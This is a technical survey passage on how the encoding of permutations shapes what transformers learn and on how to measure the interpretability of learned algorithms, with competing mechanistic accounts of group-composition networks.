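When the starting weights are random, the equality holds between distributions of ratings.

The proof depends on the encoding. If each letter is a pattern over several coordinates, and different letters share coordinates, then reordering coordinates to swap Y and Z will usually change the other letters too. In the experiments of Brugiapaglia and colleagues, networks with such encodings partly generalized to new letters. This is the clearest case in which the encoding determines whether a network can learn the intended rule.

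Changing the architecture can also remove this limit. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), which contains an earlier form of the argument, mentions adding a copying operation or making different connections share weights. A transformer uses the same embedding table at every position, so exchanging Y and Z applies to both positions in a word and turns YY into ZZ. The theorem then no longer implies that YY and YZ get the same rating, but the network still might not learn the rule.

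With permutations, the problem arises when an experimenter trains a network on up to five items and tests it on six. Every list of six items contains the token 6, which never appeared in training. A Lehmer code contains a new digit, 5, only when the permutation begins with 6, or in one case out of six. A reduced word contains the new letter s5 unless the 6 stays in last place, so it appears in five cases out of six. This gives the Lehmer code an advantage unrelated to how well it suits the task, although its sixth position is also new to the network.

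### How much computation a notation requires

Cook and McKenzie (1987), in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space*, compared one-line notation, which they call pointwise, with cycle notation, using two classes of problems, NC¹ and FL. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logic gates can solve in a number of stages proportional to log n. FL contains those that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory, enough to hold a few numbers up to n. FL includes all of NC¹. In 1987 nobody had proved that FL is larger, but Cook and McKenzie thought it likely. A problem is *complete* for FL if solving it in NC¹ would bring all of FL into NC¹, so complete problems probably need more stages than NC¹ allows.

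| Problem | Input | Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change notation | Cycles | List | In NC¹ |
| Change notation | List | Cycles | Complete for FL |
| Decide whether two numbers share a cycle | List | Yes or no | Complete for FL |
| Multiply two permutations | Lists | List | In NC¹ |
| Multiply two permutations | Cycles | List | In NC¹ |
| Multiply two permutations | Cycles | Cycles | Complete for FL |
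| Multiply n permutations | Cycles | List or cycles | Complete for FL |
| Apply a permutation m times | List | List | Complete for FL |
| Apply a permutation m times | Cycles | List | In NC¹ |

Lists are difficult because following a cycle can take up to n look-ups, each of which depends on the one before. Applying a permutation many times is easy when its cycles are already written out. To apply (1 3 2)(4 5) a hundred times, we divide 100 by the length of each cycle. The remainder is 1 for the cycle of three and 0 for the cycle of two, so 1, 3 and 2 each move one step while 4 and 5 stay put, which gives the list 31245. The difficulty of multiplying two permutations in cycle notation depends on the form of the answer, so an experimenter needs to control the output encoding as well as the input encoding. The experiments with written numbers, discussed later, vary the two separately.

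Common theoretical models treat a transformer with a fixed number of layers as a circuit whose number of stages doesn't grow with n. NC¹ contains everything such circuits can compute, so if FL is larger than NC¹, a transformer modeled this way can't extract cycles from lists of every length. A network might learn to find parity by counting either inversions or cycles. Counting inversions takes many comparisons, but they can all happen at once. Counting cycles is at least as hard as deciding whether a list forms a single cycle, which is another complete problem. So for long lists, a transformer that finds parity is more likely to count inversions than cycles.

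The theory doesn't rule out either method for short lists. If each layer doubles the distance traced along a cycle, about four layers are enough for 11 items.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is difficult for transformers in another way, which theorists have studied mostly on strings of bits. There the question is whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and flipping any bit changes the answer. The *average sensitivity* of a function f on n bits is

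$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s(x,f),$$

where s(x, f) is the number of bits in x that would change the answer if flipped. For parity it is n, the maximum. For deciding whether most of the bits are 1s it grows like √n, and for reporting the first bit it is 1.

A transformer with enough layers can compute parity. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that one layer isn't enough, because the average sensitivity of any function a single layer computes grows only slightly faster than the square root of the input length. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity with standard softmax attention. Earlier constructions used two or three layers but relied on less realistic features, such as position vectors that depend on input length. But training rarely finds such solutions for long inputs, as Amiri, Huang and colleagues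 (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit out of n typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. To turn such a small shift into the opposite answer, the network needs large weights or strong amplification from layer normalization, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries and so magnifies differences when the spread is small. This amplification is fragile. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights of a network that computes parity will substantially change its answers, so training has to find a very small region of possible weights.

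Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on parity and three less sensitive functions, on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. The parity networks became steadily more fragile as the inputs grew longer. For the other functions, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. When a network output the running parity after every bit, its fragility stayed low even with around 300 bits.

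How easily a network learns the parity of a permutation should depend on the encoding. A permutation is odd exactly when its Lehmer code has an odd number of odd digits, so learning parity from this code is nearly the same task as learning parity on bits. In one-line notation, no entry can change alone, but exchanging any two entries flips the parity. Sensitivity therefore gives little reason to expect either of these encodings to be easier than the other. With a reduced word or cycle notation, the network only has to count letters or bracket pairs (about three pairs on average for 11 items). Parity should therefore be easier to learn from a reduced word or cycle notation, and the learned algorithm should count tokens instead of comparing entries.

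These predictions go beyond Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which covers only bit strings, very long inputs and transformers without a causal mask. Vasudeva and colleagues later studied functions of inputs other than bits. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that they found lower sensitivity goes with more robust networks and less fragile solutions. Parity is also learnable on short inputs. Hahn and Rofin report 39 successful training runs with 25 bits, more than twice the length of an 11-item list.

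### When the answer depends on later positions

A causal mask creates a different obstacle. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a network receives a permutation matrix, followed by a string scrambled by that permutation, and has to restore the original string. For example, the permutation 31254 turns "abcde" into "cabed". The paper considers a simplified *decoder-only* transformer, which has a causal mask and attention layers but no MLPs. It proves that for any number of layers, any weights and any permutation except the identity, there is some string that the network can't restore anywhere among its internal vectors.

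Undoing a scramble always requires moving at least one item to an earlier position. In "cabed", the "a" must move from the second position to the first, but the mask prevents the first position from receiving anything from the second. Writing the restored string further along doesn't help, because there are fewer positions after the input than items in the string.

Alur and colleagues found two ways around this. Without the mask, two attention layers are enough. The first layer copies the permutation matrix to the positions of the scrambled string, and the second uses it to move each item back to its place. They also trained one network with the mask and one without it on permutations of ten items. The mean squared error was about 2.5 with the mask, no better than guessing, and about 0.00015 without it.

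The other solution keeps the mask but adds blank tokens after the input, one per item. Their content doesn't matter, because they only provide positions late enough to use the whole input. The theorem limits what a network can compute at each input position from the tokens up to that point. It doesn't imply that ordinary language models can't invert permutations, because a model that writes its answer after the question already has positions that can use the whole input.

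The same limit suggests where to look for intermediate results. Suppose a transformer with a causal mask reads 31254 and has to find its length, the number of inversions. It can build the left-hand Lehmer code, (0,1,1,0,1), as it reads, because each digit depends only on the current and earlier entries. It can't build the ordinary Lehmer code, (2,0,0,1,0), at the same positions, because the 2 depends on entries that come after the 3. The digits of either code add up to the length, but an analyst who probed each position only for its ordinary Lehmer digit might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't count inversions.

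### What to expect from an experiment

The firmest predictions are that certain changes to the encoding make no difference, so those changes are useful as controls. An experimenter could train one group of networks on ordinary lists and another on lists with renamed digits. Any gap between the groups would have to come from chance or a mistake in the set-up, so the experimenter could use its size to judge how large a gap between lists and cycles must be to count as a real effect.

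Predictions that the encoding will change what a network learns are less certain at the sizes researchers use, because they concern long inputs or simplified networks. A transformer that handles at most 11 items may have enough layers and training examples to overcome the obstacles. Where the predictions hold, they are mainly about whether a network can learn a task, and only indirectly about which algorithm it will use.

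None of these results measures how easy a trained network is to interpret. A solution that is hard to find by training may be simple to explain, and a shallow circuit may be hard to follow. Theory alone is enough to compare the interpretability of two encodings only when both lead to the same distribution of trained networks. Neither group of networks can then be easier to understand than the other, once the analyst has translated the tokens back.

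## What would make one learned algorithm more interpretable than another?

One network can give the length of every permutation of five items by storing all 120 answers, while another can be just as accurate by comparing entries and counting the inversions. Most people would call the second network easier to explain, but a researcher comparing encodings needs a measure that others can check.

Researchers haven't agreed on a measure of interpretability. The main candidates are faithfulness (whether an explanation of how the network works predicts what happens when someone alters its activations), size (how short the explanation is), proof (how much the explanation shortens a proof of the network's accuracy), recovery (whether independent analysts arrive at the explanation, and how quickly) and use (whether the explanation leads to correct predictions or new knowledge).

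### Why simpler measures are not enough

Testing a network on permutations left out of training would show whether it had only memorized a table of answers. But high accuracy on new examples doesn't indicate how hard the learned algorithm is to explain.

Probe scores are an inadequate measure of interpretability because a network may not use the information a probe can read. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron has the value 1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, and it has no outgoing connections. A linear probe could read the gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron can't affect the model's output.

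Resemblance to a textbook algorithm is also a poor guide to interpretability. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that a network's architecture may follow the steps of a known algorithm while its trained weights bear no clear relation to that algorithm. A network can also learn a method that differs from the textbook one but can be explained in a sentence. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers. The transformers pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, whereas the textbook algorithm goes through the numbers and remembers the largest so far.

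### Faithfulness

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way to say that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The analyst writes a candidate algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and matches each variable with a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part.

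Analysts test this with interchange interventions. Their usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all interventions tried}}.$$

In the earlier example of a network that counts inversions, the analyst swaps activations thought to hold the first digit of the Lehmer code. If 930 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted answer, the score is 0.93.

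The score needs a baseline, because a swap that does nothing will sometimes match the prediction by chance. For permutations of five items, the first Lehmer digit is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so two random permutations share it one time in five. A swap that does nothing would therefore score 0.20 if the task is to find the length. If the task is to find the parity, it would score 0.52, because the two digits only need to be both even or both odd.

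Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. In that case, the analyst needs an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. To intervene, the analyst swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search trains a map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. The analyst then calculates the score on new pairs of inputs.

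Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an analyst can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if there is no limit on how flexible the map can be. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that each layer's activations still determine the input, and that some setting of those activations produces each possible answer. A flexible enough map can then work out the input from the activations, run the candidate algorithm, and choose activations that lead to the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

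Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One yes-or-no task gave a network two pairs of vectors and asked whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal. With a flexible map, an untrained network scored over 80 percent. Another task gave language models a sentence in which one person hands something to another, and asked for the recipient's name. Flexible maps reached 100 percent on models with random weights, which had learned nothing about names or sentences.

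One obvious solution is to limit the maps, for example to linear ones, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose internal representations were clearly not linear. According to the paper, nobody had found a variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Permutation experiments also use small networks trained on a single kind of data, so linear maps might miss information those networks store nonlinearly.

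Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem only shows that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that an analyst can learn the map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. Analysts can therefore test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it, and run the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores nearly as well, analysts can learn little from the score about what training produced.

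*Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can mislead. The researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, for the "carry" in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so moving the "no carry" value from the second sum to the first should produce 81. A linear map found two dimensions in which this worked well. But removing those dimensions altogether only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent.

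The map had combined two unrelated directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other shifted the answer by 10. The model apparently didn't use the first to control the second. A high interchange score is therefore much more convincing if ablating the same activations also reduces the network's accuracy. A small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, though, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

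Both tests cover only the parts an analyst has named. *Causal scrubbing* also tests the claim that the other parts don't matter. It replaces activations with their values from other inputs wherever the analyst's account implies that the swap should make no difference, then measures how much of the performance remains. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that full confidence in an account will require some variant of this method.

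Faithfulness doesn't measure how easy an account is to follow. A complete list of a network's weights is the most faithful account of it, but explains nothing to a human reader.

### Size

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured interpretability by the size of the smallest *circuit*, or part of a network, that can do a task on its own. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code.

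For each task, the researchers searched for the fewest nodes (such as individual neurons) that kept the loss at 0.15 when every other node was frozen at its average activation. A loss of 0.15 means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They then counted the edges, or nonzero weights, in the remaining circuit. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

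One of these tasks was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. In a reverse test, the researchers ablated the circuits and left everything else intact, and performance collapsed.

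A circuit's size depends on the unit counted. The quotation circuit has 9 edges but only 3 neurons and attention heads in total. A circuit with few edges can also be unclear if those edges are hard to explain. Sparse training seems to make individual edges easier to explain too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Still, Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

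Another way to measure size is to turn the network into a program and count the lines. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using a version of RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Their method first translates the whole network into a program. This translation is exact if the network's normalization steps can be replaced by linear ones. The method then removes every part that makes little difference and, where it can, replaces learned parts with simple operations from a library. The researchers keep the shortest program that makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

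Two transformers, one with one layer and one with four, were trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The full translation of the one-layer network into a program had 56 lines, while that of the four-layer network had 16,201,616. After simplification, both programs had three lines. They compute how often each character occurs and use those frequencies directly as scores for the answer. So the size of a network, or of its literal translation, can be a very poor guide to the size of its algorithm.

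The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some network could handle inputs longer than those in its training data, and failed on the three for which no network could. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks for those three tasks had no short program to find, but acknowledge that their method could also miss one. Line counts can also mislead because a single line can contain a function that is hard to interpret. Their program for sorting numbers includes a learned function that matched nothing in the library, so they had to examine its inputs and outputs to see what it did.

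*Description length* measures an algorithm's size in bits instead of lines. Each entry in the stored table from the start of this section is the length of a permutation of five items, a whole number from 0 to 10. An entry therefore takes about 3.5 bits, and the whole table takes about 415. For 11 items, the table would need about 230 million bits, whereas a program that counts inversions would stay almost the same size.

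Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the description length of an explanation into

$$L=\underbrace{L(\text{wiring})+\sum_{\text{parts}}L(\text{part})}_{\text{structure}}+\underbrace{L(\text{interpretation})}_{\text{relating the parts to human concepts}}.$$

The length of the structural description depends only on how the analyst has divided up the network, so a computer can minimize it. How much explanation the parts need depends on what the reader already knows. A mathematician may need only a few words to understand a method based on Fourier transforms, while another reader would first need a course in them. Minimizing the structural description alone can make the whole explanation longer. If a new way of dividing the network shortens the structural description by 200 bits but produces stranger parts that take 300 more bits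 to explain, the whole explanation grows by 100 bits.

Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to reproduce what each part of the network does to within a chosen tolerance, then look for the shortest explanation that passes. This rules out false explanations, however short. The weak point is that nobody yet knows how to measure the effort an explanation takes to interpret without asking people.

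### Proof

An account of how a network works can also make it easier to prove the network's accuracy. One way to prove accuracy is to run the network on every possible input. Someone who understands the mechanism can skip most of those runs, so we can measure how much an account explains by how short it makes the proof.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starts. Each transformer takes four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. The table shows three of these kinds, with guarantees averaged over all the transformers.

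| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| The network's calculation splits into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also, attention grows with the size of a number, whatever the last number is | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many free values someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the account. The second proof works because, in a transformer this simple, success on certain inputs with at most three different numbers guarantees success on the rest, so the number of cases scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. The third proof needs fewer cases still, but its guarantee is weaker because it must assume the worst case for everything the account leaves out.

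To compare two networks, a researcher could fix the guarantee at, say, 95 percent and compare the lengths of the shortest known proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. An inaccurate account of the network leads to a weak guarantee, and a complicated account leads to a long proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger when the simplification behind the proof was closer to what the network did.

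The main weakness is noise. Real networks contain many small irregularities that roughly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Their networks had one attention layer and no MLP, so the problem would probably be worse in the transformers used for permutations.

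The size of the task also matters. Understanding the algorithm could save much more work with 11 items than with five, because running a network on all 120 permutations of five items is already a short proof of how it behaves.

### Recovery

The most direct test of interpretability is to give a network to several analysts who don't know what algorithm it learned, then record how many identify the algorithm correctly and how long they take. This only works if the experimenter already knows the algorithm, which isn't the case for an ordinary trained network.

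*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 84 small transformers built from known programs. Other researchers had translated each program into a transformer, then retrained the transformer so that its weights resembled those of an ordinarily trained network while its parts kept their roles. AI agents analyzed these networks. They were told which parts of each network mattered and saw examples of its inputs and outputs. For each part, an agent examined the activations, proposed a role, and tested the proposal with ablations or interchange interventions.

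The results depended heavily on which language model the agent used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at labelling, choosing the right label from five options for 79 percent of the parts, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the network's overall task, succeeding in 83 percent of cases, while the weakest of the four models succeeded in 25 percent. Describing in writing what each part did was harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually proposed sensible roles for the parts, but they often failed to test them properly because they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that didn't run.

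Two people graded a sample of the descriptions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, and 1 is perfect). This shows that people can grade accounts of small networks consistently, but not that independent analysts would reach the same account.

How interpretable an algorithm is also depends on what the analyst can access. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, Claude received only the middle-layer weights of small models trained on Python code, English, or romanized Japanese, and had to name the language without a list of options. It succeeded in 5 of 15 attempts. Of the 9 attempts planned in advance, 3 succeeded, short of the 7 required for a successful replication.

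For networks without ground truth, a second analyst could try to rebuild the network from the first analyst's account. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes such a test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 described models for 17 tasks in at most 200 words each, and the researchers had each model rebuilt twice from its description. If the description only states the task, the second analyst can build a network that gives the right answers by another method, so the rebuilt network would also have to match the original under interventions.

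A recovery score depends on the analyst as much as on the network. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared people and AI agents at reverse engineering ordinary software. On two tasks, the best agents understood the programs about as well as the top human experts and finished 4.2 to 7.2 times faster. Comparing recovery times for two networks therefore means little unless the same analyst, or similar ones, worked on both.

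Analysts may also know the answer already. Khan and colleagues left out two well-known circuits because an agent might repeat the published explanation. The same could happen with networks that multiply permutations, since researchers have published several accounts of what they learn, some of them disputed.

### Use

An account of a learned algorithm is useful if it tells people something they didn't know, such as where the network will fail. To measure this, an analyst can use the account to write down predictions for new kinds of input before running the network, and compare them with predictions from someone who hasn't seen the account.

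One circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This account predicts two kinds of mistake. A very long nested list should look flat because the other tokens dilute the signal. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also make a flat list look nested. The network made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although nobody had reverse engineered them.

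Suppose our account of a network is that it finds the length of a permutation by counting the letters in its reduced word. The first two letters of the word s1 s1 s2 cancel, so the word isn't reduced and its permutation has length 1. If the account is right, the network should answer 3 for this word.

An account could also teach mathematicians something new, such as a direct method for one of the tasks marked "Convert" in the earlier table. This is a demanding standard, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight.

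It is hard to score fairly how useful an account of a network's algorithm is. If the network never fails, even a good account can't be used to predict failures. Some predictions also don't require an account, since anyone might guess that a network will struggle with inputs much longer than those it trained on.

### When the criteria disagree

Suppose two small networks count the inversions in a permutation of three items, and both receive its entries as three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Network A has three neurons, which output 1 if *a* > *b*, *a* > *c* and *b* > *c* respectively, and 0 otherwise. The network adds these outputs. Each neuron has two incoming edges and one outgoing edge, so the network has nine edges.

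Network B has one neuron, which has the value 1 if *a* > *c*. The network calculates

$$a-c+2-[a>c],$$

where the bracket stands for the neuron's value. This takes five edges: two from the inputs directly to the output, two into the neuron and one out of it. The formula is correct for all six permutations:

| Permutation | 123 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* − *c* | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
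| Value of the neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both networks are perfectly accurate, and these accounts are perfectly faithful. Network B is smaller, but analysts would probably recover network A's algorithm sooner, because each neuron in network A checks one pair of entries, as the definition of an inversion suggests. Network B ignores the middle entry, and most people would have to check all six cases to believe that it works. The trick also doesn't extend to longer permutations. For example, 1234 and 1324 have the same first and last entries, but 1234 has no inversions and 1324 has one.

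In the sparse transformers, the bracket circuit has 4 edges and the quotation circuit, from a different network, has 9. But 283 edges connect the bracket circuit to the rest of its network, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the smaller bracket circuit to be harder to trace for someone who doesn't already know which task to look for.

Combining the criteria into one number would hide such disagreements, and any choice of weights would be hard to defend. It makes more sense to treat faithfulness as a requirement, as Gauderis and colleagues do, and to report the other scores separately for accounts that meet it. If networks trained on one encoding scored better on all of them, the claim that the encoding leads to more interpretable algorithms wouldn't depend on which definition of interpretability the researcher preferred. If those networks had smaller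 circuits but took analysts longer to understand, the researcher should report both results.

The scores also depend on how hard analysts have searched. A short program or proof shows that a simple account exists, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one yet. A difference in scores between two encodings is therefore informative only if analysts put similar effort into both.

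## How can one tell which algorithm a network has learned?

Analysts need a candidate account of how a network works before they can score it. The textbook algorithms for the task are an obvious place to start. They are known to solve the task, but the network may have learned another method. Three research teams have studied the same small network design on the same permutation task and published three different accounts of how it works.

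### Three accounts of one network

The task is to compose two permutations of five items. Each of the 120 permutations is a single token, so the network has to learn from examples how each permutation rearranges the items.

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number *l*(*x*), which depends only on the left permutation, to a number *r*(*y*), which depends only on the right one. It then applies a *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The score for a candidate answer *z* is

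$$f(z\mid x,y)=b(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\operatorname{ReLU}\left[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\right],$$

and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest score. With 128 neurons, an account has to make sense of about 46,000 weights.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A *matrix representation*, an algebraic term unrelated to a network's internal representations, assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix of their composition. The permutation matrices described earlier are one example. They all leave the vector (1,1,1,1,1) unchanged, and removing that direction reduces the 5×5 matrices to 4×4 matrices, which form the *standard* representation. The *sign* representation assigns each permutation its sign, 1 or −1. Both are *irreducible*, meaning they can't be split into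 smaller representations. S_5 has four other irreducible representations, besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation.

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The input weights look up the matrices of *x* and *y*.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives the matrix of *xy*.
3. For each candidate *z*, the output weights multiply this matrix by the matrix of the inverse of *z* and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, the *trace*, is largest when *z* = *xy*, because the product is then the identity matrix.

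In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Removing the rest reduced the test loss by 70 percent. They also ablated the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of *xy*, and the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 of random guessing. Ablating the parts that depended on *x* alone or *y* alone made no difference, although those parts made up 77 percent of the variance in the relevant neurons and the *xy* part made up only 11 percent. Over 50 random starts, the networks learned different sets of representations, most often standard and sign.

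Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-number sign representation. In their account, each neuron sorts the permutations into a few *cosets* and treats all members of a coset alike. A *subgroup* is a set of permutations that contains the inverse of each member and the composition of any two, such as the 24 permutations of five items that leave 5 in place. Composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5.

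One neuron, for example, tests whether the composed permutation sends 1 to 5. This happens exactly when the permutation applied first sends 1 to the number that the second permutation sends to 5. The neuron's weights give the numbers 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the number to which the first permutation sends 1 and subtracts the value of the number that the second sends to 5. The result is zero only when the two numbers match.

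In the earlier example, the first permutation, 21345, sends 1 to 2, and 2 has the value 2. The second, 31254, sends 4 to 5, and 4 has the value −2. The difference is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron is active and the output weights favour candidates that don't send 1 to 5, including the right answer, 13254. If the difference were −4, the ReLU would output 0, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. Similar tests for all 25 pairs of numbers are enough to identify the composed permutation.

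To check this account, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S_5 for the one whose cosets best fitted each neuron. They scored each fit by dividing the sum of the variances within the cosets by the neuron's total variance. In these networks and 100 more trained on S_6, over 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1. The vast majority of those scored below 0.000001, meaning they responded almost identically to all members of a coset. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks.

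They also altered the networks in ways whose effects their account predicts. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons should not reduce accuracy, because inputs that cancel still sum to zero, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Reversing only one should stop matching values from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because a single neuron can then detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that Stander and colleagues argue the matrix account can't explain.

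Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. Suppose the right answer is 31254 and the candidate is 31245. With full permutation matrices, the trace counts the positions where the two lists agree, so here it is 3 (the standard representation gives one less). The two permutations also share three cosets of the form "sends *i* to *j*", one for each agreement. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore rank the candidates in the same order as one that computes traces, so a correlation between scores and traces isn't evidence for one algorithm over the other.

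### What a stricter test found

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. What was missing was how the neurons combine. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. (For permutations of four items, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, *b* and *b*′, and all the neurons in a circuit share a direction *a*. If ρ(*x*) is the matrix of *x*, the circuit's score for *z* works out as

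$$-\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\operatorname{ReLU}\left[a^{\top}(b-b')\right].$$

When *z* is the right answer, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ is the identity, so each term contains the inner product of *b* and *b*′. That product is largest when *b* and *b*′ are the same point, which is exactly when the ReLU gives 0, so the right answer does not receive the largest penalties.

Both earlier observations follow from this formula. A neuron's weights come from the entries of a single matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. The weights take only five values, because a permutation can move a point to only five places, and so they are constant on cosets. The new account also explains why networks learn another 4×4 representation of S_5 much less often than the standard one. Its smallest set of points has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of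 25.

Wu and colleagues then turned accounts into proofs of accuracy for 100 new networks, using the approach described in the previous section. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0 percent accuracy for every network. Their own account gave an average lower bound of 50.4 percent, with bounds near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 for the rest. It didn't hold in 45 percent of the networks, because the direction *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. The matrix account doesn't specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

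A guarantee of 0 percent doesn't refute the coset account, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because such proofs assume the worst case. But when they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, the results went in the same direction. This weakens the evidence for the coset account, because an intervention supports one account over another only if the two predict different results.

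Part of the common ground now has theoretical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU and that train on every pair of inputs. It proves that an idealized form of gradient descent almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with weights of the form *a*ᵀρ(*x*)*b*, which Wu and colleagues had already found in trained networks. The theorem doesn't explain the cosets, though, because it doesn't require *b* to belong to a small set of points.

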